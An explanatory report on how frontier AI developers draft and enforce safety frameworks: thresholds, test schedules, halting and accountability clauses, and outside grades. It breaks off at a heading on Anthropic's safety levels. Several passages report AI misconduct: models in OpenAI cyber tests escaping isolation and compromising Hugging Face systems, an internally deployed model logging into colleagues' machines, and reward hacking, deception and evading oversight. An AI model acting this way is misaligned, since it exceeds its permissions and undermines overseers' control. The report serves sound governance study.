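# Safety frameworks agreed before each step of an advanced AI project: how they are drafted and enforced

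## What it means to agree safety rules before each step

A frontier AI safety framework is a written policy that states what tests an AI developer's next model must undergo and what the company will do about the results. The developer writes it before knowing how the model will turn out. "Frontier" refers to models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, each publish such a framework, and nine other companies had done so by the time METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks deal mostly with severe harms: help in making biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. They rely on companies building AI in steps and being able to stop between one step and the next.

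### The steps of a frontier AI project

In pretraining, the first step, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts text well. The developer cannot reliably tell in advance what the model will be able to do, so a dangerous ability may come as a surprise. The weights can also be stolen as soon as they exist. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that anyone who holds the weights can undo that training.

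The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, often by writing code or operating other software, and a scoring system rewards success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists what can go wrong as models get better at these tasks: reward hacking (collecting the reward without doing the intended task), deception, and entering systems without permission.

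Evaluation happens during training as well as after it. Testers try to draw out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation, and if they do it badly they will underrate the model. Thorough elicitation can also be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company ran its models with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

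Internal deployment means that the company's own staff and systems use the model before its public release, if it has one. The model works close to the company's code and passwords. In one session that OpenAI replayed to test new monitoring, a model noticed that a resource was missing and, without a good reason, began logging into other machines and trying to log into colleagues' machines. OpenAI judged the incident low in severity.

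Once a company releases a model, some users will look for "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get the model to break its restrictions. If the company publishes the model's weights, it cannot take them back. Later changes, such as new tools, better prompting or further training, can also make the model more capable than it was when the company tested it.

Each step calls for different safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, pairs research with sealed-off computing environments. It pairs internal deployment with close monitoring and alignment tests, which check that the model behaves as intended, and release with protection against misuse and misbehavior at scale.

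### If-then commitments

The basic unit of a framework is the if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the company will have safeguard Y in place, and will delay if it does not. In an example from the Carnegie Endowment primer, X is the ability to advise a would-be attacker so well that he has a substantial chance, greater than 10 percent for instance, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The attacker has no deep expertise, but probably has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months. Y has two parts. The company may offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store the model's weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Under this commitment, a developer that cannot provide these safeguards should not release the model, or even keep it.

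X in such a promise is a capability threshold, a described level of ability that triggers required safeguards. A full framework needs more than a list of thresholds. It has to answer five questions in advance:

1. What does the company test?
2. When does it test?
3. What result triggers what response?
4. Who decides?
5. Who can check?

Vague wording can leave any of these questions open. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which by itself does not commit the company to testing at any particular step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is firmer on the third and fourth questions. A model that reaches the "High" threshold cannot be released until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards while it is still in development. An internal Safety Advisory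 Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023 as the "responsible scaling policy", where scaling covers any increase in what AI systems can do. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) followed on September 26. METR asked for five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. These cover the same topics as the five questions, although METR's summary has more on who can check than on who decides. According to AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?*, Anthropic's policy had four "AI Safety Levels", each with stricter safeguards than the one below, loosely modeled on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.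 Anthropic left the upper levels largely undefined. METR expected that voluntary promises would not be enough to contain the risk, and a month after publishing its page it edited the text because readers worried that people would treat such policies as a substitute for regulation.

### One test result, handled two ways

A hypothetical company plans to launch a model on March 20. On March 6, its biology testers report on a trial in which forty volunteers with no laboratory training attempted a harmless stand-in for the hardest stages of producing a pathogen. Nine of the twenty who had the model finished, compared with four of the twenty who had only a search engine. If the model gave no help, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in its favor about one time in eleven.

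Under ad hoc oversight, the company has capable safety staff but no rule. The head of product, the head of safety and the chief executive meet. One of them brings up the one in eleven figure. Another thinks the volunteers were unusually quick learners, and a repeat would take two months. These may be good points, but everyone at the meeting knows which answers would keep the launch date.

Now suppose the company had published a rule a year earlier. Under the rule, if at least 40 percent of the volunteers using the model finish, the model cannot launch until a filter on biology requests has withstood two weeks of attack by an outside team. The head of safety applies the rule, and only the board can grant an exception, in writing. An outside reviewer receives the raw data. Nine out of twenty is 45 percent, so the rule applies. The launch can still go ahead on March 20 if the filter is ready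 by March 6 and passes the test, but it will be delayed if nobody has built the filter.

| Question | Still open without a rule | Still open under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| What is tested | Whether this trial measures the danger at all | Whether the testers drew out the model's full ability |
| When | Whether to launch now and repeat the trial later | Whether a change to the model after March 6 calls for a new trial |
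| What triggers what | Whether nine in twenty is alarming, and what would make up for it | Whether the outside team attacked the filter hard enough |
| Who decides | Who has the last word in the meeting | Whether the board will grant an exception |
| Who can check | Whether anyone outside ever hears of the result | How much the reviewer may publish |

The rule leaves plenty of room for judgment, but mainly it changes the default. The launch now waits unless somebody can show that a condition holds or persuade the board to sign an exception, whereas before it would have gone ahead unless somebody won an argument for delay. OpenAI's account of its training safeguards describes a real rule of this kind that works on a much shorter timescale. When automated monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects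 them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company decided before any particular alarm went off that the teams should stop when in doubt.

### Whether to commit early

The argument for early commitment is that on March 6 everyone can calculate what a delay would cost, whereas a year earlier nobody knows which product the rule will delay. Setting the rule early therefore makes it easier to base the threshold on the danger. It also gives the company a year to build the filter, which it could hardly do in two weeks. There is some evidence that early commitment works. Anthropic (2026) says its first policy made safeguards a condition of launch inside the company, and so pushed staff to develop the filters against chemical and biological misuse that its third safety level required. It activated that level's safeguards in May 2025. The company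 is assessing its own policy, and nobody knows what it would have built otherwise, but the filters exist and the policy had called for them in advance.

People also reinterpret warning signs after they appear. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a promise that someone could have written in 2020, to pause development if AI appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. The post argues that AI models have since done these things or come close, and that companies should act as if they had made the promise. This promise was written with hindsight, so it is weak evidence of what a careful drafter would have chosen in 2020. A defender of the companies could reply that the behavior turned out to be manageable, but if a company had published the rule in 2020, that defender would have had to argue this openly against a rule written in advance.

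Outsiders cannot catch a company breaking a standard it never stated. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a forum post from the week the idea became public, lists as one benefit that outsiders could predict what a developer would do. It also supports making the promises conditional. People who expect danger soon and people who doubt it will ever come can both sign an if-then promise, since the doubters expect it to require little of them beyond the tests.

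The argument against agreeing rules in advance is that the drafters are writing about systems that do not exist yet. When Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy, language models were essentially chat interfaces; by 2026 they browsed the web, ran code and carried out long chains of actions. The thresholds also proved much less clear than the company had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. OpenAI had a similar problem. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, in August 2026 the company considered its original framework, which dated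 largely from December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

Rigid rules can also distort the measurements they depend on. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, reports Anthropic's reasoning that crossing a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. In the invented case, testers who know that a result of 40 percent will stop the launch have a reason to recruit slightly less capable volunteers. A company that does stop may let a less careful rival take the lead. METR anticipated this in 2023 and suggested a clause that would let a developer continue if its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other remedies, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its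 own work was no longer safe.

Safety frameworks can also give false assurance. Many readers took Anthropic's early promise to pause as binding, although a footnote contained an escape clause, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting the misunderstanding. People who believe that a developer will stop by itself have less reason to press for a law that would make it stop. Anthropic dropped the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but on balance came to accept it, because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep.

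These objections are strong against numbers and named safeguards that a company fixes years ahead, but much weaker against the other parts of a framework. A company can settle who decides, who sees the raw data, and which way an unclear result counts without foreseeing a model's abilities. Drafters also know more as the step gets nearer, which is a reason to agree rules before each step instead of once for the whole project. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, moves in this direction by proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The drawback is that commercial pressure has already started to build when a company writes its rules close to the step.

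### Who the agreement is with

The value of an early promise depends on who can release the company from it. Most frameworks began as agreements within a company. The leadership adopts rules that bind its staff and can usually amend them, so the pressure to keep the promise comes from the board, the employees and the risk to the company's reputation.

A company may also have to answer to a regulator for its safety rules. The word "agreed" fits loosely here, because regulators do not usually negotiate the text. California, for example, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework but lets them describe their own thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to address California's law and the EU's code of practice. It kept its older framework as the foundation, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. A company can still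 revise its framework, but it cannot exempt itself from the duty to have one and follow it.

Agreements between companies have progressed the least, though they would most directly address the fear of losing ground by stopping alone. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people, with safeguards required before each step up. A company that signed such an agreement could not exempt itself by changing its own policy, but it would need a way to check whether its competitors were complying.

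## What a published framework contains

Since the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, twenty companies have promised to publish a safety framework. A drafter can borrow from the twelve published frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, which come from the largest developers and from firms such as Magic, a coding start-up, and Naver, a South Korean internet company. METR's site still showed that edition of the comparison on November 20, 2026. In it, METR divides the frameworks into nine parts and counts how many contain each.

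| Part | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Process for updates | 12 | None |
| Security of the weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
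| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

METR counts a weak clause the same as a strong one. A company meets METR's accountability criterion by stating an intention to set up oversight, so it is not surprising that all twelve companies do. The least common element is a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in testing. Without that commitment, a model can cross the company's own thresholds without the company noticing.

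### Scope and threats

A scope clause has to specify which models the rules cover, at which steps, and how much harm is enough for the rules to apply. Companies differ widely on the amount of harm, so "catastrophic risk" may not mean the same thing in two frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an example draft with blanks for a company to fill in, suggests thousands of deaths or the equivalent of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number and refers to harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would meet OpenAI's definition, fall short of METR's figure for deaths, and almost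 certainly fall outside Anthropic's definition.

A framework also needs to define carefully which steps it covers, and to include internal deployment explicitly if its drafters want the rules to apply there. OpenAI's governance framework covers released models, but it covers models in internal use only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. An unreleased model that could help an employee build a weapon seems to be out of scope.

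A usable clause on threats describes who would do the harm, what that person lacks today and what the model would add. The biological clause of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, nearly does this. It covers a model that enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon, for instance through detailed advice. G42's general trigger for cyber risk is much less specific. It applies when a model's capabilities "could facilitate cybersecurity threats", which is true of almost any model that can write code.

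A company can also list a threat without saying what would require it to act. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because, it said, the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed out that the first version had set a "Critical" level for models that could persuade almost anyone to act. The risk returned as "harmful manipulation", one of four in the governance framework of 2026. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI may be right about that, but no test result would oblige it to act on manipulation before a launch.

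### Thresholds and the test schedule

A threshold clause should describe an ability precisely enough that two testers with the same results would usually agree on whether a model has it. It should also use binding language. xAI relies more than most companies on benchmark scores, which are easy to check, but describes them as thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

Many results will be unclear, and a good clause specifies in advance which way they count. OpenAI's governance framework mentions that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but presents this cautious practice as an example of what it has done, not as a promise to do it again. METR's draft makes such caution a rule by requiring the company to put the safeguards in place unless it can produce reasonably strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability.

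METR's draft also has the most usable test schedule. The company runs its full evaluation in three situations:

- when a model first exceeds the draft's early warning scores;
- when a model has had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last model that went through the evaluation;
- at least once every six months, to catch improvements made after training.

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in method. If the last evaluated model took 10^25 operations to train, a successor trained in the same way needs a new evaluation at 4 × 10^25. If the company has meanwhile learned to get the same performance from half as many operations, the evaluation is due at 2 × 10^25. The draft gives no way to measure such gains, so a drafter should add one. Otherwise the company could postpone an evaluation by underestimating its own progress.

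OpenAI's governance framework also contains a six-month interval, but it requires only a decision, whereas METR's requires a test. Every six months the company decides whether to update its report on its most capable models. The company need not update the report if the models' abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code. Lighter tests may take place "from time to time".

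### Safeguards and conditions for halting

All twelve companies promise safeguards on release. Amazon says that when a model crosses one of its thresholds, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards", but it doesn't specify how well the safeguards have to work or against whom. For a model that could assist with chemical or biological weapons, METR's draft requires security that would stop most cybercrime organizations and insiders from stealing the weights, a requirement that a security firm can test.

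OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearly better than the old one but still not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally do not specify a level of assurance. The criticism seems fair, since OpenAI's own leadership decides what is sufficient. The standard could be reasonable if someone independent made that decision.

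The main table in Anthropic's policy has one column for the company's own plans and another for its recommendations to the whole industry. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to succeed, which would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. Its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. The company acknowledges the difference and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Anyone checking whether Anthropic keeps its policy should use the column of company plans.

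A halting clause has to specify what stops, what triggers the stop and what ends it. METR's draft covers all three. The company must stop work to improve the general capabilities of the model in question and of any comparable or stronger model, so it cannot move its staff to a sister project. The stop begins if the company cannot confirm, within four weeks of starting its evaluation, that its security matches the model's abilities, and it lasts until the company can. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold "and cannot be mitigated", but an outsider would also need to know how long Meta may try to mitigate the risk before it has to stop.

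METR counted six companies with conditions for halting both release and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The count used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic has since replaced its promise to pause with commitments that depend on what competitors do, which leaves five companies with an unconditional promise, if the others have not changed theirs.

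A company can stop without having promised to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. Amodei (2026) announced the pause on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling the company's recent measures voluntary steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". For now, Anthropic's behavior is stricter than its promises. With a written clause, competitors, customers and regulators would know what starts a pause and what has to happen before it ends.

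### Accountability, transparency and amendment

A usable accountability clause makes a particular person responsible for ensuring that the tests happen and that safeguards keep up. METR's draft does this, and adds a yearly audit by an outside organization and a way for employees to report breaches anonymously. OpenAI's governance framework names the legal entities responsible for compliance in the United States and the EU, so a regulator knows whom to pursue. Its clause on outside experts is weaker, since it says the company "may solicit" their input, and OpenAI could comply without consulting anyone.

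Transparency clauses often fail because of their timing. METR's draft requires a company to publish a report within two weeks of having both approved it internally and put the model on sale. A company that kept its strongest model for its own use would therefore never have to publish the report on that model. Anthropic's recurring Risk Reports depend less on launches. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), has a section on how it covers unreleased models and another on what has changed in the policy since the previous report.

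Anthropic also publishes goals with dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, that by January 1, 2027, its internal team should find ways around its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic said it would judge this with a report comparing the two sets of findings, and it rated its own confidence "moderate". It declared the goal met on October 6. This is a good model for drafters because outsiders knew the target, the deadline and the test before the result came in. However, Anthropic wrote the comparison itself, and it describes roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

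Every framework says that it will change, and it should, but outsiders need to see each change in time to object. In METR's draft, a committee approves any update at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company publishes it on the day it takes effect, with a list of changes and links to earlier versions. This gives the committee time to think, but the public sees the update only once it is in force. OpenAI allows itself longer to publish. It presents material updates to its governance framework to a board committee "for oversight" and publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update, so a new rule could govern a launch before anyone outside the company has read it. A stricter clause would require publication some weeks in advance, except for changes that tighten the rules.

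### Starting from METR's draft

METR wrote its draft for developers whose models are well behind the frontier. These developers need to run only inexpensive standard tests as long as three conditions hold: their models score below a set level on general benchmarks, the models score below set levels on benchmarks for biology, hacking and AI research, and the developer has not trained them specially on chemical or biological data. If any condition fails, the "Frontier Measures" apply, including the full evaluation and the halting rules described above.

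The Frontier Measures also reverse the usual burden of proof by requiring the company to write a safety case before training its leading model further. The case must argue that the next round of training will not take the model past a threshold for which safeguards are missing. The evidence comes from test results, transcripts of the model's work, and trends relating computing power to performance. The company may not train until a third party approves the case, and then only as far as the approved case allows.

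A company can easily fill in the blanks for who runs the tests, which committee reviews them, and which auditor receives the scores every three to six months. The benchmark scores are harder. METR's reference figures come from 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it suggests the frontier of early 2024 as an example of where to draw the line. A company that kept that line in late 2026 would probably put any competitive new model under the Frontier Measures at once. Moving the line up to just below today's frontier would be a mistake, because models somewhat behind today's best may already be dangerous. The line marks the point below which inexpensive tests are enough, and that depends on what a model can do, not on how far ahead its competitors are.

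A drafter should make at least three other changes. The deadline for publication should run from first internal use as well as from launch. The company has four weeks to confirm its security, during which it may go on developing a model whose weights it might be unable to protect, so the draft should either shorten that period or ban further training until security is confirmed. The Frontier Measures should also be more detailed. METR warns that they may not be adequate for the most advanced developers, and a company that reaches that level will need more than the draft provides.

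### The frameworks in force

The table below uses the latest versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks and, for the other companies, the versions that METR compared in December 2025. Companies revise their frameworks often (Anthropic has issued five versions since February 2026), so a row may be out of date and is worth checking against the company's own site. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

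| Framework | Main threats covered | What triggers action | Promise to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Described levels of capability or use | No unconditional promise |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | "High" and "Critical" capability | Release and development |
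| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Cyber, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Risk tiers and a judgment of the remaining risk | Release; development only by implication |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | "Critical Capability Levels" | Release and development |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Cyber, chemical and biological | How far a model uniquely enables a threat scenario | Release and development |
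| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN, cyber, advanced autonomy | Ratings from low to critical | Release and development |
| G42, Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological, cyber | Capability thresholds | Release and development |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN, cyber, automated AI research | "Critical Capability Thresholds" | Release only |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, loss of control | Mostly benchmark scores | Release only |
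| Naver, AI Safety Framework | Misuse, loss of control | No capability thresholds | Release only |
| Magic, AGI Readiness Policy | Cyber, AI research, self-replication, biological | Illustrative capability levels and benchmarks | Development only |
| NVIDIA, Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Cyber, CBRN, manipulation, discrimination | Risk category based on capability, use and autonomy | Development only |
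| Cohere, Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malicious use, harmful outputs | No capability thresholds | None |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the least settled of these frameworks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting it after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version among its posts from October 7 to November 9. In late September, OpenAI was also working on a framework to codify its safety documentation for training runs. Until OpenAI publishes a replacement, its main public promises are in a text that it considers out of date.

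### Why OpenAI has two documents

OpenAI (2026) explains that the Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. It is both the document California's law requires OpenAI to publish and the public summary of the safety framework OpenAI keeps under the EU's code of practice.

Separate documents for company policy and legal compliance make some sense. Laws define catastrophe in their own terms and cover models based on the amount of computing used to train them, and OpenAI wants to be free to use other definitions in its own policy. Anthropic also deals with California's requirements in separate compliance documents.

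The two OpenAI texts overlap a good deal. The governance framework's second CBRN tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's "High" biological threshold almost word for word (meaningful help that enables a novice to create a known threat), and its third tier repeats "Critical". The consequences differ. The governance framework states plainly that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but it does not require safeguards during development for "Critical" models, as the Preparedness Framework does. It says only that a model with acceptable risk may be approved to continue development.

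The split affects enforcement because California's duty to comply applies to the governance framework, while the stricter rule on development is in the other document. A breach of that rule would probably damage OpenAI's reputation before it raised a legal question. A drafter who splits a framework this way should at least mark which promises appear in both texts.

### Independent grades

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, is the most detailed of several attempts to grade the frameworks. It scores all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyzes and mitigates risks and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score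 52 percent, well above any current framework but still far from complete. Almost all the companies failed to put a number on the risk they would accept, to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for risks nobody had thought of.

The scores are low partly because the frameworks are judged by the standards of older industries, which can quantify risk because they have long records of failures. AI developers have no such records for catastrophes. But this doesn't explain the gap on pausing, since a company can specify a stopping point without knowing any probabilities. That gap also qualifies METR's finding that eight policies contain conditions for halting development, because a policy can contain such conditions without specifying which capability would trigger them.

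The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies more broadly. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. Safety frameworks are one of six areas in the index, which also include current harms and information sharing, so a company's overall grade is weak evidence of how good its framework is.

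A high score for a framework would show only that a company had written good rules, not that it follows them, that its tests detect what they are supposed to detect, or that the rules will still be there when they become burdensome. Anthropic replaced its policy with a new version less than three months after these gradings.

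## Setting the thresholds that trigger action

Most of the safeguards in a framework apply only once a model reaches a threshold. The safeguards come too late if drafters set the threshold too high. If they set it too low, the company pays for protection it doesn't need and will soon want to raise the threshold.

### From a harm to a threshold

A drafter can set a threshold by choosing a harm, describing how a model could contribute to it, finding the step where the model makes the difference, and setting the threshold at the ability the model would need for that step. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends much the same method for cyberattacks. It advises companies to start from the worst plausible outcomes, using past attacks, expert surveys and workshops, then write scenarios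 that specify the attacker, technique, stages and likely damage.

In an invented example, a criminal group with ordinary hacking skills and no experience of power systems tries to cause a week-long blackout across a large region. The group has to get into a power company's office network, cross into the separate network that controls the equipment, take over the equipment, and stop the engineers from restoring power. Experts estimate its chances of completing these stages as 50, 2, 50 and 20 percent, each assuming that it has completed the earlier ones. Its chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

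A model that made entry to a power company's office network certain would only double an attack's chance of success. A model that raised the chance of crossing from there to the second network from 2 to 20 percent would increase the attack's chance of success tenfold, to 1 percent. Because the crossing is the bottleneck, the threshold should describe how much a model helps people of ordinary skill make it. If power companies later make their office networks much harder to enter, the bottleneck may change, and the threshold should be revised to match.

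In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic bases its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons on scarce human expertise, which it identifies as the main barrier to developing them. A model crosses the threshold if a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

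A model can also add to the danger by increasing the number of attempted attacks, even if each one is no more likely to succeed. The Frontier Model Forum found that most companies' cyber thresholds are variations on two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out whole attacks without human help. The first makes an attempt more likely to succeed. The second also lets one person run many attempts at once. A framework that covers only one of these abilities will miss part of the risk.

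### Compute, capability and risk

The computing power used in training is the easiest trigger to measure, and a company can calculate it before training begins. But computing power tracks harm poorly, and a fixed limit becomes less meaningful each year as algorithms improve. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, used an estimate that better algorithms were worth a 2.8-fold increase in computing power per year. At that rate, a developer could match a model two years later with about an eighth of the computing power, and so stay well under a limit that the original had exceeded.

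A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm itself, so it tracks harm as closely as a trigger can. It is also the hardest threshold to measure, because there is no record of AI-assisted catastrophes.

Capability thresholds fall between the two on both counts, which is probably why they are the most common type in the frameworks. Testers can observe whether a model finds a software flaw, but they still have to judge what an attacker could do with that ability. Meta uses a similar type, the outcome threshold, which describes an event instead of an ability. One example is the automated takeover of a company-sized network that is fully patched and protected by multi-factor authentication.

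A company can use more than one kind of threshold. The Forum suggests using computing power to pick out models that deserve attention, then comparing them with a reference model on benchmarks to see whether anything important has changed. A risk threshold can help earlier, when drafters decide how much capability is too much.

### Google DeepMind's Critical and Tracked levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's policy, centers on Critical Capability Levels. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and sets the levels at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. Three of the five levels concern misuse for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches the "acceleration" level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the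 past, and the "automation" level when it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

This method depends heavily on the analysts' list of paths. Google treats a model below every level as acceptable for development and release, because it should lack the abilities needed for severe harm. If the analysts have overlooked a path, a model that can follow it will pass. The acceleration level has a different weakness, because a model reaches it only after its use has sped up progress.

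Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level. A model that crosses one might reach the critical level before its next full assessment, so the company analyzes the risk and prepares a response. If it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead.

In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which are thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not "severe", rather than early warnings of a critical level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post the company updated at the time, describes them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. Of the two levels so far, one covers weapons of mass destruction and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second when it understands its circumstances and evades basic oversight so well that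 Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

| | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Significant | Severe |
| Where Google has set one | Weapons of mass destruction; stealth and situational awareness | Weapons of mass destruction; cyber; manipulation; AI research (two levels) |
| What Google must do | Assess the remaining risk and apply proportionate safeguards | The same, with a safety case |

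At the misuse levels, Google has to make the remaining risk acceptable before releasing a model externally, but not before using it internally or training it further. At the levels for AI research and stealth, it also has to do so before high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI researcher, welcomes the tracked levels but points out that the two levels for weapons of mass destruction differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google doesn't explain in practical terms. It also calls the stealth definition vague, because nobody outside Google can tell which tests would decide whether a model meets it. That criticism is fair, but the definition usefully counts a model as having reached the level if Google is unsure whether it could undermine human control.

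### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangers before setting thresholds for them. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible route from the model to severe harm;
- tests can measure the relevant ability;
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
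- people could not already cause it with older tools, such as those of 2021;
- the harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

The second criterion makes sense for a policy based on tests, but it excludes dangers that nobody can yet measure, however severe. OpenAI puts several of these in a separate research category without High or Critical thresholds. They include nuclear weapons, which the company cannot fully study without classified information, and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards.

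For the dangers it tracks, OpenAI defines "High" as a capability that significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" as one that creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In AI research, a model is High if its effect, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if, for example, it lets the company make a generation of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate for a Critical model.

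OpenAI could use its rewrite of the framework to fix the link between harm and threshold. The governance framework covers harms starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion, yet its top cyber tier has the same wording as Critical, for which severe harm means thousands of casualties. If a company derived its thresholds from harms, a much smaller harm would normally lead to a lower threshold. OpenAI does not explain why the wording stayed the same.

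### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

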